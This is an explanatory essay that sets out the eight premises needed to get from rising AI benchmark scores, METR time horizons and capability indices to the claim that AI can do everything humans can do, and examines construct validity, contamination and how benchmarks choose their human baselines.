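# Extrapolating AI capability curves from benchmark tasks to everything a human can do

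## What the charts show and what is inferred from them

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mainly by giving successive systems the same tests and plotting the results over time. Many of the curves climb towards human performance on those tests, and a good number have passed it. Forecasters, company leaders and commentators extend the curves to later years and to untested kinds of work, and in the boldest versions to AI that can do everything a human can do. That last inference, called the extrapolation argument here, needs eight separate assumptions to get from test scores to a claim about all human abilities. Evidence for one assumption is seldom evidence for the next.

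### Benchmarks, scores and baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. In ClockBench, a simple example, the system reads the time off analog clocks, and its score is the percentage it reads correctly. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that the best model scored 50.1% and people scored 90.1%. The 90.1% is the human baseline, which is the measured result of a specified group of people on the same tasks. Charts present this result as the human level.

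METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, built a suite of software and research tasks. They range from a three-second multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script to an eight-hour project to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) counted each attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a result that varies by degree, such as a speed-up, they set a pass mark meant to represent human performance. Their human baseline is a time rather than a percentage. They had skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt most of the tasks, and recorded how long the successful attempts took.

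A score records how one system did on one set of tasks, while a capability is a lasting ability that applies to many tasks, including ones outside the test. For example, SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of programming problems from large open-source projects. The statement that a model solved 76% of these problems reports a score, but the statement that it can do a software engineer's work attributes a very broad capability to it.

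### Three kinds of chart

The most familiar chart sets scores against a human line. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, drew an early version. They rescaled each benchmark so that the first recorded score sits at −1 and human performance at 0. If *s₀* is the first score, *h* the human baseline and *s* a later score, the plotted value is

(*s* − *h*) / (*h* − *s₀*).

Curves for different tests then start at the same depth and cross the same line, so the reader can compare how long each took. Machines took decades to pass the human estimate on older benchmarks and a few years on newer ones. Kiela and colleagues used the chart to illustrate saturation, which occurs when the best systems score so high on a benchmark that it no longer distinguishes between them. They wanted to replace fixed tests with ones in which people keep writing new examples to fool the current model. They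 did not offer the chart as evidence that the models had human-like language ability, and they thought the models were far from having it.

Stanford HAI's 2026 version of the chart covers eleven benchmarks between 2012 and 2025. It plots the best model's score each year as a percentage of the human baseline, so 105% means 5% better than the baseline. Models have matched or passed the baseline on older tests of image classification and language understanding. By 2025, they had also reached it or come close on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics. They remained below it on two benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, and OSWorld, in which the system operates a computer.

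The choice of scale changes how large a gain looks. On OSWorld, the best score rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within 6 points of the human score, which is therefore about 72%. The same gain is a rise from 17% to 92% of the human level on Stanford HAI's scale, and from −1 to −0.1 on the scale of Kiela and colleagues. For SWE-bench Verified, Stanford HAI reports a rise from approximately 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025, but it lists raw scores of only about 76% and 77% for two leading models released in the autumn of 2025. The figure near 100% is presumably a percentage of the human baseline, not the percentage of problems solved.

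A chart of this kind is made up of many short curves, none of which spans the whole period. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a Second Thoughts essay on METR's study, uses an example to show why this makes forecasting difficult. Someone who had the speech-recognition curve in 2013 might have guessed the 2015 scores, but could not have known that reading comprehension would take off after 2016. Nobody has yet written tests hard enough for the systems of 2035, so there are no scores to forecast.

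METR's chart plots each AI system's time horizon against its release date. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR reads it off a curve that shows how the system's probability of completing a task varies with the time the task takes a person. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples, and a time horizon that doubles at regular intervals appears as a straight line.

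Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon at 50% success was 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. In their fitted trend, the horizon doubles every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Horizons at 80% success were shorter by a factor of four to six, but their doubling time was nearly the same, at 204 days.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human expert, not how long the system can work unattended. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the organisation posts new measurements, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between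 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and gets results that vary between attempts on the rest.

Even this chart ran short of hard tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. By the same account, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding.

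The remaining kind of chart plots a capability index, which is one number per AI system computed from its scores on many benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps its own version. METR used Anthropic's version in an investigation, published on 5 November 2026, of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR described this as roughly two years of historical progress in one year.

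That result depends on which systems the chart includes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that the public models alone could support a case for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks adding Anthropic's unreleased internal models rules out that reading.

### From the curves to everything people do

The people who draw these charts tend to hedge their projections, but others often drop the hedges when they cite the charts. Kwa and colleagues wrote that *if* their results generalise to real software work, the trend predicts systems that can automate many month-long software tasks within five years. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, went further and called METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", a claim that Witkin quotes and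 attacks in *Against the METR graph*. *How do you measure an AI boom?* (The Star, 2026) reports that optimists cite the chart as proof that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can do most of what a skilled human can do, is close. Naam, another critic, recalls in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that for years the chart was one of the clearest ways to convey that AI would soon surpass the human intellect.

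From METR's findings at Anthropic, thezvi extrapolates that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human help, may be less than a year away. He calls this a "naive extrapolation" and adds that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

Heads of AI laboratories make similarly broad claims. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted at Davos in January 2026 that AI models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates across multiple fields within one to two years. His prediction is reported in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and checked by people. Amodei argues less from charts than from a feedback loop in which systems that are good at coding and research help build the next systems, which are better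 at both. The curves still matter to this argument because METR's chart mostly measures coding and AI research.

Forecasts differ in the level of capability they predict. Sarma and colleagues list a range of targets. The target in OpenAI's charter is "most economically valuable work". The "high-level machine intelligence" in expert surveys is a stronger target, at least in the version that requires machines to outperform people at every task. Forecasting that AI will do most economically valuable work takes a shorter argument than forecasting that it will do every task.

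### The eight premises

Written out in full, the extrapolation argument goes from rising scores to AI that can do everything a human can do by these steps:

1. A score measures a capability. A high score on SWE-bench Verified has to come from an ability to repair software, and not from something peculiar to those particular problems.
2. The human figure stands for what people can do. The 90.1% on ClockBench, or the eight hours on a METR task, comes from certain people working under certain conditions. The argument treats it as a fact about people.
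3. The unit on the vertical axis means the same along the whole scale. Ten percentage points near the top must be as large a gain as ten near the bottom, and a tenfold increase in task length must be the same step wherever it occurs.
4. Scores combine into one general quantity. Clock reading, programming and science questions have to reflect something common to them all, so that one number, or one bundle of rising lines, can stand for "AI capability".
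5. The past course of that quantity shows its future course.
6. The tested tasks represent tasks at work. This is a matter of coverage, meaning how well the tested tasks represent the wider set about which someone makes a claim. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score them. Results on them have to carry over to whatever lands on an employee's desk.
7. Success on tasks amounts to doing jobs. If a system can do each task in an accountant's year, it can be the accountant.
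8. Paid tasks cover what people can do. The step from every job to everything a human can do assumes that nothing important lies outside employment, including how people bring up their own children or make peace after a quarrel.

The third premise is the least intuitive. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, illustrates the problem with temperature. The step from 1°C to 2°C is as large as the step from 2°C to 3°C, but 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C because the Celsius scale does not start at a true zero. Saying that AI is improving at a steady rate requires a scale with equal steps, and saying that it has become "twice as capable" also requires a true zero. METR's axis measures time, which has a natural zero, but time is a proxy for difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026)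 disputes that going from 3 minutes to 30 is as hard for an AI system as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Each premise can be false even if the other seven are true. A benchmark could measure programming ability perfectly and still use a human baseline that represents very few people. A trend could continue for another decade on tasks that don't resemble anyone's work. A system might do every paid job and still lack abilities that no employer has asked for.

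The charts also depend on some premises more than others. METR's vertical axis shows human times, so a mistake about the people used for the baseline shifts every point on the chart. An index depends most on the premise that scores can be combined into one quantity. A forecaster who claims only that AI will write most software by 2030 doesn't need the eighth premise or most of the fourth.

If a premise is false, the inference fails, but its conclusion could still be true. AI might come to do everything people do in a way that no current chart gives evidence about.

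### Extrapolating over time and across tasks

"The curve will continue" can refer to two different extrapolations. The fifth premise is an extrapolation over time, a prediction of how later systems will do on the same tasks. The sixth, seventh and eighth premises extrapolate across tasks, from how a system does on the tasks it was tested on to how it would do on tasks that nobody has given it. Each of these three covers a wider range of human activity than the one before. Researchers can check an extrapolation over time by running next year's models on the same tasks, provided the tasks are still hard enough to tell the models apart. To check an extrapolation across tasks, they have to build a test for the new tasks.

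*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding software, fits a straight line to the logarithm of METR's time horizons and extends it to estimate when they will reach a skilled person's workday (8 hours), workweek (40), workmonth (167) and workyear (2,000). It resamples the models 10,000 times to get a range of dates. The paper notes that this range reflects variation among the selected models but not uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks.

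A workmonth of 167 hours is 91 times o3's time horizon of 110 minutes, or about six and a half doublings. At seven months per doubling, AI would reach a workmonth about 45 months after April 2025, around the start of 2029. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions a possible acceleration to a doubling every four months, which would move the date up to the middle of 2027. Kwa and colleagues say they extrapolated "naively" and give a range from mid-2028 to mid-2031.

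METR measures time horizons mainly on tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so it cautions that a two-hour horizon does not mean a system can do all the intellectual work a person can do in two hours. In other domains, including self-driving and computer use, it found similar exponential trends but different absolute horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

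The slope of a curve may carry over to a new kind of work even when the level does not. Suppose that time horizons in another field double every seven months, as in software, but are 100 times shorter. That field then trails software by between six and seven doublings, or nearly four years. If its horizons are 1,000 times shorter, the lag is close to six years. When the slopes match, a forecaster can treat the gap between fields as a delay, but it would be a mistake to claim that today's systems can already do the other work. If the slopes differ too, the delay has no fixed length.

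The forecast by Kwa and colleagues extrapolates both across tasks, from their suite to real software work, and over time, to systems five years later. A forecast about everything a human can do may cover the same number of years, but it has to extrapolate to a far wider range of tasks.

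## Whether a test score measures a capability

Extrapolations over time and across tasks both assume that test scores measure a particular ability. If the scores instead reflect a different ability, or familiarity with the test, then the extended curve is a forecast of the wrong thing. Psychologists have long had the same problem because they can't directly observe qualities like intelligence or extroversion, which they call constructs. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its users say it measures.

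GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Question Answering), a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, is a good test case. According to a discussion in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, specialists reviewed and tried one another's questions to make sure that the chemistry questions, for instance, are hard for physicists. "Google-proof" means that a web search should not help an outsider much. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, it presented the model's GPQA score as a measure of graduate-level reasoning. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examines this example at length. The model had picked the right option on a large share of the questions, and Premise 1 of the extrapolation argument is the step from that result to "reasoning".

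### Reliability and contamination

A test is reliable if repeating it gives nearly the same result. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is reliable. Similarly, a model's GPQA score might barely change from one run to the next, but that wouldn't show whether the model had reasoned its way to the answers or remembered them.

In the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) points out that people want reliable estimates of capabilities, and benchmarks are only a means to that end. Someone who wants a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-predicting system behind ChatGPT, to file their taxes does not care about its score on any particular mathematics test. Kearns hopes that many flawed benchmarks of the same ability can together give a decent estimate because their errors will average out. That works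 when the errors are independent, but if every test is multiple-choice, averaging the scores won't remove the distortion that format introduces.

Contamination is a more specific problem. It occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or close variants of them, so the model can recall answers it would otherwise have to work out. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, cite GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems. When researchers wrote a new set of similar problems, scores dropped significantly, probably because contamination had inflated scores on the original set. This can happen without cheating, because developers train on so much of the internet that it is hard to remove all the test material.

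Contamination makes a test invalid, but an uncontaminated test can be invalid too. A new, unpublished vocabulary quiz is uncontaminated, but it doesn't test reasoning. A laboratory that shows it kept GPQA out of its training data has answered only one of the objections to describing what the score measures as "graduate-level reasoning".

### Three accounts of a valid test

Psychologists disagree about what it would take to deal with the rest. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) sorts their answers into three accounts and asks which one suits LLMs.

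The strictest account of test validity comes from the psychologist Denny Borsboom. He holds that a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. GPQA would measure reasoning only if there were something inside a model that is its reasoning, and one model outscored another because it had more of it. If the better model had simply absorbed more chemistry, GPQA would not be a valid test of reasoning, however well its scores correlated with those of other tests. Evidence of such a cause would have to come largely from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. So far researchers in that field have mostly traced narrow things, such as how a model represents Paris or the Golden Gate Bridge, or how it adds two numbers.

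Freiesleben thinks this is too much to ask of LLM research at present. A follower of Borsboom could reply that nobody should then credit LLMs with capabilities at all. Freiesleben finds this overly restrictive, because people use capability terms to describe and predict what a model will do, which doesn't require a theory of what it has inside. The follower could also identify the ability with the behaviour itself, but that gives up the causal part of the account, because doing well on one kind of task doesn't cause a model to do well on another.

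Samuel Messick and Michael Kane assessed validity by the conclusions people draw from a test score rather than by the test alone. On their inferential account, a score supports a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. From a model's GPQA score, someone might infer that the model can answer similar questions, then that it can produce answers without a list of choices, and then that it would be useful in a laboratory. If one of these inferences fails, the earlier ones still hold. A university that used the score to decide whether to replace research assistants would also have to defend that decision, because Messick counted the consequences of using a test as part of its validity.

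This approach is attractive because nobody needs to settle whether a model "really" reasons. Freiesleben objects that it also gives little help in working out what reasoning is. That matters less for narrow targets such as weather forecasting, which he had examined with Sebastian Zezulka in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). Kane himself accepted that inferences about abstract abilities need a theory of the ability.

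In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described what such a theory would look like. They held that an ability gets its meaning from its predicted relations to other abilities and to things people can observe. They called this web of relations a nomological network, and on their account a test is valid if its scores behave as the network predicts. Freiesleben prefers this account, and as a starting point he borrows the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities. That theory has three levels: narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory in the middle, and a single general factor at the top. Reasoning is then a weighted combination of tasks like continuing a number sequence, completing a syllogism or planning several steps ahead.

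By this standard GPQA can't be a reasoning benchmark on its own. At best it is one ingredient. A team following Freiesleben's procedure would draw up the network before writing any questions, and then build a test for each narrow task. For each of these it would check that

- the questions represent the task fairly (content validity);
- two independently written tests of the same task give similar results (concurrent validity);
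- the score predicts the real-world outcome, if anyone intends to use it for that (criterion validity).

Then the team would combine the task scores and compare them across many models. Reasoning scores should rise with scores for working memory, which the theory treats as related (convergent validity), and should be unrelated to scores for emotional intelligence, which it treats as separate (discriminant validity). If models' GPQA scores correlated with their scores on science trivia but barely with their scores on syllogisms, the team would have to drop the label "reasoning".

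When a prediction fails, it is hard to know why. Freiesleben mentions studies in which models score extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory. The tests may be bad, or the theory may be wrong about LLMs, whose reasoning may not depend on working memory as a person's does. He would suspect the tests first because benchmark design is still immature, but a determined defender of a benchmark can always blame the theory. Borsboom worries instead that correlations, however strong, are never enough to show that a test measures a capability. Freiesleben replies that a real cause would produce correlations, so finding them is at least necessary.

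Kearns's work points to a problem that may be more serious in practice. Psychologists use statistical methods to infer the abilities behind human test scores. When researchers apply these methods to LLMs, the main "ability" they find is often a proxy for model size. Larger LLMs tend to do better on nearly everything, so GPQA scores would probably correlate with scores on a test of working memory, and might well correlate with scores on a test of emotional intelligence, even if the underlying abilities were unrelated. Unless researchers account for size first, such correlations are much weaker evidence of a link between abilities in LLMs than they would be in people.

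On all three accounts, a high GPQA score alone is far from enough to establish a capability. One account also requires a mechanism, another a defended chain of inferences, and the third a pattern across many other tests.

### Exams made for people

When a person passes a bar exam, a law firm can infer many abilities that the exam did not test. It can expect the new lawyer to remember on Thursday what a client told her on Monday, notice when the client is upset, and ask for help when a case is beyond her. Examiners can leave these abilities out because people who can pass the exam mostly have them, or because other parts of life have already screened for them. The exam is valid partly because passing it correlates with these other abilities in people.

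An LLM reaches the pass mark differently from a person, by training on far more legal text than anyone could read. It might also gain the other abilities found in people who pass, but nothing guarantees this, and finding those abilities in people is no evidence that a model has them.

Abilities that go together in people already seem not to always go together in AI models. In Stanford HAI's figures, models rival people on PhD-level science questions, yet even the best model misreads about half the clocks in ClockBench. We would expect a person who can answer those questions to be able to tell the time. Kearns also cites several studies in which trivial changes, such as a paraphrase or new names in an arithmetic problem, drastically shifted LLMs' scores. Exams for people seldom ask the same question in several wordings, as Bean and colleagues observe, because examiners have had little reason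 to.

Bean and colleagues also give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. The problem writers pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy. This is harmless with human contestants, because someone who can solve the problem can also work through larger numbers. Bean and colleagues report that LLMs struggle with larger numbers, so a good AIME score would not predict how well they handle them. A newer model, or one with a calculator, may not have this weakness, but its AIME score would not show whether it does.

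Test scores can also understate what a model can do. About a fifth of the benchmarks in their review require answers in a structured data format such as JSON. A model that gets the format wrong can look incapable of a task it can do.

Freiesleben argues that psychologists' decades of work validating intelligence tests such as the Wechsler scales on people don't establish that the tests are valid for LLMs, because many of the conditions for validity depend on who takes the test. For example, the items may be in an LLM's training data. He still wants to start from a human theory of reasoning, because people who hear that a model "reasons" will draw the conclusions they would draw about a person, and a definition that drifted away from the human one would mislead them. Researchers then have to check the theory's predictions afresh on models. This is easier than testing people, who get tired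 and have limited time, because researchers can easily run another benchmark on the same LLM.

### What benchmark builders report

Bean and colleagues reviewed published papers to see how much of this checking benchmark builders do. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of the conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the others. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. They then used a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to screen these for relevance. They had first compared its judgments with human ones on 50 papers, where it reached an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 84%. Finally, 29 expert reviewers sorted the remaining 522 papers by hand and kept 445.

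The reviewers coded each paper for the ability it set out to measure (the "phenomenon"), the task, the scoring metric and the claims its authors made. Here is some of what they found:

| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it measures | 78.2% |
| Uses at least some artificially constructed tasks | 40.7% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Scores at least partly by exact match with a set answer | 81.3% |
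| Compares results using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Compares results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Offers evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |

More than a fifth of the benchmarks therefore have no stated definition of their target. The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions they did find to be contested, with "harmlessness" as a typical example, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks rest on a widely agreed definition. The low figure for statistics is also troubling, because without an estimate of uncertainty a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead is just chance.

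The percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest, because coding papers like this takes judgment. Two reviewers separately coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review and everything after 2024, including METR's time horizons, which Nguyen and Fithian assessed with their own validity checklist. Most importantly, the review counts what authors did and reported. A benchmark with no definition and no statistics might still measure something real, though its builders have given little reason to believe so.

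Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and try them out on GSM8K, which its makers describe as a probe of informal reasoning:

1. Define the ability, including what the test leaves out. GSM8K's makers say that its difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues would like to know how much comes from each.
2. Measure that ability and nothing else. Word problems also involve arithmetic, so the makers gave their own model a calculator. It would be better to build this into the benchmark, so that every tester uses the same set-up.
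3. Choose representative questions, ideally by random sampling or something close to it, and include variations that are known to trip LLMs up. GSM8K could do with reworded versions of its problems.
4. Admit the limits of reused material. GSM8K's problems were new, but builders who borrow from an exam or an older benchmark should explain what they changed and compare results on the two.
5. Prepare for contamination. Builders can hold some questions back and insert a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find the test in their training data.
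6. Use statistics to compare models. GSM8K's makers did this, with repeated runs and standard deviations.
7. Analyse the errors. If models fail for reasons unrelated to the target ability, the test needs fixing. GSM8K's makers did no such analysis, though other researchers later did and used it to improve their models.
8. Argue for the test's validity, from the definition through to the scoring, and compare it with similar tests.

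They consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school math problems. They are more doubtful when people treat its scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, an opinion piece about the review, Bean, Hafner and colleagues readily repeat an academic reviewer's remark that the advice amounts to well-known practice for writing a valid scientific paper. They attribute the lapses to a change in what benchmark builders are trying to measure, which went from recognising handwritten digits to "reasoning" within a decade.

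### Bigger claims need more evidence

The GSM8K verdict suggests that a benchmark can be valid only for a particular claim. Salaudeen and colleagues build their framework on this idea and quote Cronbach and Meehl in support: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more evidence it needs. If a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, it is fairly safe to say that it can also do linear algebra exercises from a textbook. The claim that it has reached expert-level mathematical reasoning needs much more evidence than the same result provides.

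Their framework turns on whether the claim is about something directly observable, which they call a criterion, or about a construct. Accuracy on a PhD qualifying exam is a criterion and scientific reasoning is a construct. They then apply the framework to GPQA, using only the evidence in the paper that introduced it:

| Claim based on a GPQA score | What has to be true | State of the evidence, according to Salaudeen and colleagues |
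|---|---|---|
| The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in three sciences | The questions cover those sciences fairly, and the result holds for other question sets | Good on the whole: experts wrote the questions and far outperform non-experts, though some topics may be missing |
| The model can answer scientific questions in general | GPQA scores also predict results on other scientific questions | Partial: human experts provide a reference point, but there is no check against later performance or real exams |
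| The model can diagnose patients | Scientific and medical reasoning also share an underlying ability that GPQA captures | Missing, along with any agreed theory of how the two kinds of reasoning relate |
| The model has a general ability to reason | GPQA also covers the components of reasoning, agrees with other reasoning tests and does not mainly reward knowledge | Unverified on each point |

The same score supports the claim in the first row well and the claim in the last row poorly. Salaudeen and colleagues see this as good news for benchmarks, since a poor measure of reasoning can still be solid evidence for a more modest claim. But it is a problem for the extrapolation argument, because "AI can do everything a human can do" is an even broader claim than the one in the last row.

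Under the framework, forecasters can do without premise 1 when they have outcomes to check their predictions against. If GPQA scores reliably predicted results on qualifying exams, someone could use them for that purpose without knowing what ability lies behind them. A forecaster could likewise use a time horizon or any other curve, whatever it measures, as long as it predicts what AI systems do at work. This is a reasonable approach, and it may be the best one available for narrow forecasts. But there are no outcomes for tasks that nobody has yet tried to give an AI system, so for those tasks the forecaster has to rely on premise 1 and assume an underlying ability that would carry over to them.

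### What scores can still support

In some cases, a benchmark score has revealed something beyond the test. Greg Burnham collects several of these cases in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (Epoch AI, August 2026), which presents his own views rather than an official Epoch position. He argues that a good benchmark should help answer a bigger question than whether AI can do one specific task.

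One of Epoch's benchmarks consists of puzzles, comparable to chess puzzles, from a game Epoch has not disclosed. Models have improved at them, although their developers probably did not train them on that game. In another benchmark, MirrorCode, models have to rebuild large software packages from scratch, and they do nearly as well in programming languages with little training material as in common ones. Such results are direct evidence against the idea that rising scores reflect only memorisation. Cronbach and Meehl would have asked for this kind of evidence, because it comes from testing models on tasks where memorisation alone would fail. Benchmarks can also show that an ability is missing. In Epoch's EBR-bench, models play a long strategic board game repeatedly and have so far shown little sign of learning from one game to the next.

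There is some reason to think GPQA measures a real capability. Epoch's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* notes that GPQA was finished at the end of 2023, before there were reasoning models in their current form, which work through a problem at length before answering. It continued to separate stronger from weaker systems for about two years, though it is now saturated. A test that depended on the quirks of one generation of models would probably not have lasted through such a change.

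Burnham also discusses why scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, even in subjects that seem unrelated. One possible reason is a general capability behind all of them, something like IQ in people. If so, a high score in one field is some evidence about fields that nobody has tested. The other possibility is that companies want each new model to look better at everything, so they may buy training data for one field after another, which would raise the scores together. Models would then lag in any field that no company had paid for. Burnham doesn't claim to know which explanation is right, but the answer matters a great deal for projecting benchmark curves onto all human work.

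The tests also have a lot in common. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes classic benchmarks as text-only tasks that are short, easy to grade, and done better by human experts than by AI. Even strong agreement among such tests may not extend to work that is long or hard to grade. Burnham himself says it is less clear how far models generalise to tasks whose results are harder to verify.

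The computer scientist Moritz Hardt thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, which introduces his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026), he agrees with all the standard complaints about gaming, bias and poor transfer to the real world, but he is puzzled that benchmarks worked anyway. Statisticians would have kept the test questions secret, but machine-learning researchers put them on the internet and competed on them for years, and the field still made enormous progress.

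His explanation is that models largely keep their ranking across datasets even when their scores change. Their ranking on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures, largely matches their ranking on ImageNet, the much larger image benchmark behind the advances of the 2010s. The ImageNet ranking also carries over to many other datasets. Researchers built one called ImageNot from noisy web material, making it as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size. When they retrained the main models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order. The accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets.

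Hardt doubts that LLM rankings are as robust. Developers train LLMs on different and mostly undisclosed material, so a worse model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. He proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it, to even out the preparation. When benchmarks merge many tasks into one ranking, adding a few weak models to the comparison can also reorder the strong ones. And as models become better than the people who grade them, graders become scarce. Another model can do some of the grading, but if the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction for the judge's bias saves at most half of the human grading.

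If Hardt's remedies work and the rankings hold, the rankings would support the claim that this year's models are better than last year's. That is most of what a developer needs and a fair part of what a rising curve conveys. But readers of a chart with a human line on it also compare a model's score with a person's. That comparison relies on absolute scores, which failed to carry over even between similar sets of pictures. According to the summary of Hardt's book, test scores mislead most in comparisons between humans and machines. His remedy of extra training doesn't help there, because it can put two models on an equal footing but can't do the same for a model and a chemist.

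## What "human level" means on a chart

In premise 2 of the extrapolation argument, the human line on a chart stands for what people can do. But from the same human results, a benchmark's makers could label any of several figures "human level": the average score of everyone tested, an expert's score, the best individual's score, or the share of tasks that at least one member of a panel solved.

### Averages, experts, best individuals and panels

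ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, shows how much the choice matters. Each puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, describe how 407 people tried out candidate puzzles on computers in a conference room. Their results give several human lines:

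| What the line stands for | Human level |
|---|---|
| Average over all attempts, including attempts at puzzles that missed the final set | 62% |
| Average over all attempts, apparently for the final puzzles only | 66% |
| The same results averaged by puzzle | 75% |
| Panel: share of the final puzzles that at least two people solved | 100% |

A model that scored 70% would be above one of these averages, below another and 30 points short of the panel.

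The 100% is partly a result of how the puzzles were selected. A candidate puzzle went forward only if at least two people solved some part of it within their first two attempts. This is a sensible way to make sure that people can do the puzzles, but it also puts the panel line at or near 100%, however many candidates were dropped because people failed them.

A panel's score also rises with its size. If each member has probability *p* of solving a puzzle, and their successes are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* members solves it is

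1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If ten people each have a one-in-three chance of solving any given puzzle, and their chances are independent, together they would solve about 98% of the puzzles. *H-ARC* (2024) tested people recruited online on the original ARC puzzles. About ten people tried each puzzle, and 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person. *H-ARC* notes that a thousand people per puzzle would probably have solved even more, even if none of them were individually more capable.

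The original ARC-AGI provides a small example of comparing a model with the best individual. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the competition built around these puzzles, two people tested the private set. They scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every puzzle. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on a different hidden set, using a great deal of computing power. Chollet and colleagues write that it had passed the "nominal human baseline" for the first time, though its score was still nine or ten points below those of the two people.

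An expert line makes sense only on tests where training affects performance. On GPQA's chemistry questions the experts are obviously chemists, but it's hard to say who they would be on ARC-AGI-2, where performance had no clear relationship with occupation, mathematical background or experience with puzzles. A chart that puts many benchmarks on one scale, as Stanford HAI's does, can therefore have a single human line that represents ordinary people on one test and specialists on another.

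"Everything a human can do" seems to mean everything that at least one person can do. On that reading, a system that matched the average person on every benchmark would still fall far short of what the extrapolation argument predicts. This is a harsh standard, though, because no single person meets it either. An employer would usually do better to compare the system with the person they might hire instead.

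### What a baseline needs

Most of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed have no human baseline. Where there is one, readers need a fair amount of information to interpret it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, lists what developers should report. They should state how many people took part, what qualifications those people had and how the developers recruited them. They should also report statistics on human performance, the test conditions, including what resources people could use, and any differences from the AI's test. Developers with no human baseline should explain why.

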